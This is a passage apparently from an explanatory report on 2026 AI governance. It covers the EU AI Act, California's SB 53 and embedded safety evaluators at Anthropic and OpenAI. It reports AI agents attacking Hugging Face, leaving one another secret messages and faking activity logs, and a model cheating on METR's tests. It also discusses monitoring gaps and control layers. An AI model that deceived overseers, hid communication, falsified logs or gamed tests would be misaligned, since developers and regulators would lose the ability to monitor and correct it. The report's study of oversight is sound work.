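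The companies may have a legal defence. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions, and some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover incidents during internal tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, a company is exempt only while its containment works, which gives it a reason to improve that containment. A court might disagree, because the exemption depends on what the company was doing, and OpenAI was testing. But the Hugging Face attack involved agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model, so the defence may not cover the whole incident.

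The AI Office also needs staff who can use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Requesting documents takes comparatively few resources, but evaluating a frontier model requires specialists like those AISI has spent three years recruiting.

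### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies on companies to describe their own risks. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. He signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, a year later.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes the main duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year, and must publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services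 (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

The summaries give the state some information about internal deployment. But Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes a clause that lets the developer choose a different "reasonable schedule", and the law does not require the developer to publish the summaries.

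### The incident that did not count

The attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of the reporting duty in California's AI safety law. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. On that reading, OpenAI did not have to report it.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if two other conditions are met:

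- The deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.
- It shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might satisfy the first condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They were less sure about the second, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. When they wrote in July, it was also unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

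Outside investigators later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports. The finding came out in late August, after the hearing, and strengthens the case that the incident involved deception. Cal OES nevertheless defended the narrow reading, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" reportable. A developer that must decide within 15 days whether an incident is reportable may not yet know whether its model was deceptive. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest requiring a short report whenever an incident is unexpected or reveals a security failure, and leaving the harder questions for later.

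Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. An outside auditor might have noticed the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, but a yearly audit could have finished before the models existed. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and have since called for a stronger SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

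When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on other laws, and there is no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 also prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Employees who face retaliation can sue, and the court can make the company pay their legal fees. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Companies may not enforce contracts that prevent protected reports, a rule that would have helped with the kind of exit agreement OpenAI used until 2024.

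The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic before he resigned, would probably not have qualified. The law also protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with authority over the employee or the problem.

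That list matters for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Their jobs may well have qualified them for protection under SB 53. But Tomek Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which is neither a public authority nor his employer, so SB 53 would probably not protect those conversations even if he is right about why he lost his job. Other California law protects employees in general who report suspected crimes or regulatory breaches to the authorities, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

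### What Carnegie concluded

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, a little over a year after Newsom signed SB 53, is the most thorough guide to the law. It defends the law's basic approach on the grounds that regulating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

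The guide calls the law a critical first step but finds that California still needs to improve how it evaluates models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. These are large gaps in a system that depends on verification. The state can currently read what companies write, but the law does not require an independent assessor to check it, so the state mostly has to trust the companies.

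After finishing their work on the guide, several contributors moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One member of the writing group now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The criticism of incident reporting is more persuasive because Arnold and Llerena, who work for a different institute, made the same criticism four months earlier.

### Powers held and powers used

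| Body | Can it demand information? | Can it stop a system? | Strongest known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands ethics committee | No | No | Rejected further work on a tool to predict violence; the police stopped developing it in that form |
| New York City task force | No | No | Published recommendations |
| AISI (UK) | No, access is voluntary | No | Found flaws in safeguards that Anthropic says it fixed; published test results |
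| CAISI (US) | No, access is voluntary | No | More than 40 evaluations, mostly unpublished |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, within the EU | Formal requests for information |
| California, under SB 53 | Yes, for defined reports | No | No public penalty; sued OpenAI under other laws |

The two institutes have had clearer effects on AI products than the two authorities with legal force, partly because they have had more time. AISI dates from 2023, while the Commission's powers are four months old and SB 53 is less than a year old. The institutes also work before release, when a company can fix a flaw quietly. A regulator that learns of an incident from the newspapers can punish the company, but too late to prevent the harm.

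The results also depend on what a body asks for. The West Midlands committee advised an authority to give up its own failed tool, and the institutes offered companies free help in finding faults. Neither had to make anyone give up something valuable. The US government did so when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026. That power belongs to the executive branch, and CAISI has a say in its use only if officials ask for its results.

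## What outside evaluators inside the companies can see and change

Government institutes test a model from outside the company and usually receive it when it is almost finished. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access to staff, internal records and unfinished models. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such evaluators much the same access as employees. The agreements that followed vary considerably, and most give less access than promised.

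### What outside testing misses

Apollo Research tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model may be most dangerous during internal use, long before release. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model, and an outsider with only a copy of the model cannot examine those procedures.

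For a June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI gave METR (2026) remote access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without the usual safety restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning, and written answers to a questionnaire. The model cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had tried with the same setup. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but trusted neither number. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed similar misbehaviour in internal use, and gave some of the credit to OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments".

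Within weeks, agents built partly on this model attacked Hugging Face, and the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring became clear. METR had been able to study the model but could not check how much of OpenAI's work the monitors covered.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood the review to be only a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

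### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cites banking as the precedent for embedded evaluators, because regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* summarises Anthropic's argument that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners in its offices to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic concedes the comparison is imperfect.

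The biggest difference between bank examiners and embedded evaluators is legal power. Examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change, and they can demand the bank's records. Embedded evaluators see only what the company agrees to show them and cannot order it to do anything. But bank regulators keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential, while embedded evaluators are supposed to publish theirs. Publication is therefore their main source of influence, so the rules on redaction matter as much as the rules on access.

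### The promises of September

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. He wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

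Six days later Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

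On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They wanted evaluators that frontier companies did not own or govern, that did no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay did not depend on their findings. Nothing public suggests that Accenture's pay depends on its findings, but Accenture also helps companies and governments adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth that a non-profit would not have.

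On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump: Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to ensure that they do not hack other systems unintentionally.
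2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is one page long and cannot be enforced in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and negotiate its own terms. A company could meet the accord's third requirement with an evaluator who had far less access than an employee.

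### What the companies agreed to

The companies had said little in their promises about who would control publication. Reuters found that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. The story, which The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reports that the ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. One source said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

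On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees desks, company hardware and access to its internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. The team works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

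Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level examine narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at that level, is reviewing the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons.

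OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the most detailed terms from the two companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Records | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, data, training runs and unfinished models that bear on four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
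| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Anthropic, in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, or Apollo must establish it independently | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

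METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled the assessment's scope.

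Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It analyses the numbers inside models as they run, and its results will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who can use them to find and fix faults in training. It also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce also takes no payment, and that OpenAI pays for computing and provides workspace and devices. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and the stated purpose is to check for problems with security,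 confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

Transluce has the least time of the three in the table, but it can complain directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release, if it disagrees with the company about access or redactions. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

### Apollo's terms in practice

Six assessors from Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not give models a reason to undermine their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans one report on training and another on the other three claims. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work as essential to the agreement.

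Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If OpenAI has not approved the engineer to talk to Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantial. If OpenAI has approved the engineer, Apollo can hear the account but can publish it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, such as a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the account, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions.

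OpenAI might also decline to hand over the log. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists technical infeasibility, security risks and protection of intellectual property as permitted reasons for refusing. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but the company initially decides whether a permitted reason applies. If Apollo gets the log, OpenAI can still redact it from the report as confidential. The report would keep Apollo's conclusion, and Apollo could tell readers that the evidence was missing.

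These terms make it hard for OpenAI to suppress a finding unnoticed, but they do less to protect against problems that Apollo never hears about. An engineer who knows the company will learn of a conversation with Apollo may not start one, especially a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed a researcher over his contact with METR.

### Whether this keeps the promise

Several critics said OpenAI had not given outside evaluators the employee-like access Altman promised. Tomek Korbak, a researcher OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, who was dismissed at the same time, had watched evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already made the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments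 were very narrow, that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Mowshowitz objected that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. He also noted that OpenAI justified the programme by citing its White House Accord commitments, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He still welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily and the partners were credible.

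OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Transluce expects a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

The critics are right about the access. Transluce, one of OpenAI's own partners, wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of standards does not explain the shortfall very well, because Anthropic gave METR much more access a month earlier without any standards to follow. OpenAI may have a better reason. METR also works inside Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and an assessor who learned both companies' methods could carry ideas between them, even unintentionally. Anthropic withholds model architecture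 from METR for a similar reason, though it says it generally tries to share such details when the risk justifies it.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators had already finished one inquiry inside OpenAI before the pledges. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company let in two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

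There was far too much material for three people to read. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and that researchers lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents were doing together. Delegating the reading was a serious weakness because one AI model can miss much of what another does wrong, as the AISI simulation of monitoring suggested, and an investigator who relies on it cannot easily tell what it left out.

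Even so, these investigators discovered the agents' secret messages and faked logs, and their findings were public by the end of August. Two weeks later Amodei named the attack as one of two developments that had convinced him the industry must slow down, and linked to METR's report when he described the agents' behavior. Altman made his promise about evaluators after the details had alarmed many people in the field. The inquiry, though short and incomplete, therefore had a considerable effect on the public argument. But OpenAI had paused much of its work before the report appeared, so the report cannot have caused those pauses.

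### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR ran a much larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. That is roughly 140 working days, compared with at most 18 on site for the three people who investigated the attack. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

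On 5 November, METR published a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

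Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 without it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people had answered with little effort and that one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally.

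Researchers at Anthropic mostly used the models as assistants. They told METR that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that there were early signs it would. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

### The missing evidence

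Readers cannot check much of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. It disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR wrote that people reading the public version had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would help other companies speed up too, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument is plausible, because methods of speeding up AI research are what rivals would most want to copy. But it applies to almost any evidence about recursive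 self-improvement. Outsiders most need evidence on that subject, and they may always have less of it than on any other.

A company's formal rights are a poor guide to how much it will remove from a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, covers another part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely but made no redactions. The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report, which contained less for a rival to copy.

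The acceleration study began before Amodei's pledge, and McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the study. METR's October terms allow redactions in narrower categories, but Anthropic still regards information on computing power and training as commercially sensitive. The first report under those terms will better show how much difference they make.

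### A correction to Anthropic's own report

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written internally. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company exceeded that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

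The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who decide whether its risk assessments are good enough.

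This is the clearest case of an outside evaluator using its access to correct a company's public account, which it could not have done with only the public report. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and few investors would have worried about a finding that its models were improving twice as fast as before. But Anthropic also allowed METR to publish the less flattering finding about the August report.

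METR's effect on Anthropic's decisions is less clear. Five days after the assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but McCandlish had said on the day of publication that the company was preparing its own analysis of where it stood. On 26 October, before METR had finished, Anthropic had also disclosed its delay in pretraining. METR's staff had been asking questions inside the company since August, and their questions may have influenced either decision, but nobody has said so publicly.

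### An industry standards body

Anthropic and OpenAI have both noted that embedded evaluation lacks standards. Anthropic wrote in September that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there was no settled way to pay for the work. The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and establish standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create an AI safety standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

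Such a body could settle some of the autumn's disputes by specifying which records evaluators must see, requiring private interviews with staff, and limiting the reasons for redaction. In October, METR had asked for private interviews, timely publication and openness about restrictions. Common terms would also make it harder for a company to pick the evaluator that asked for the least. But the three companies would write the rules for their own evaluators, and two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had reportedly sought strict control over what evaluators could publish.

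Without a government behind it, the body would have only the authority its members gave it through contracts or conditions of membership, and a company that disliked a ruling could leave. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers, is also private, but it can fine and expel firms because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a federal agency oversees its rules. The accord's signatories accepted that turning their commitments into law might make sense "over time", but set no date.

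The three companies would find it easier to agree on rules for evaluators' access than on limits to the pace of AI development. Amodei also wants companies to agree on such limits, but he thinks some forms of that cooperation would face legal obstacles without the government's support.
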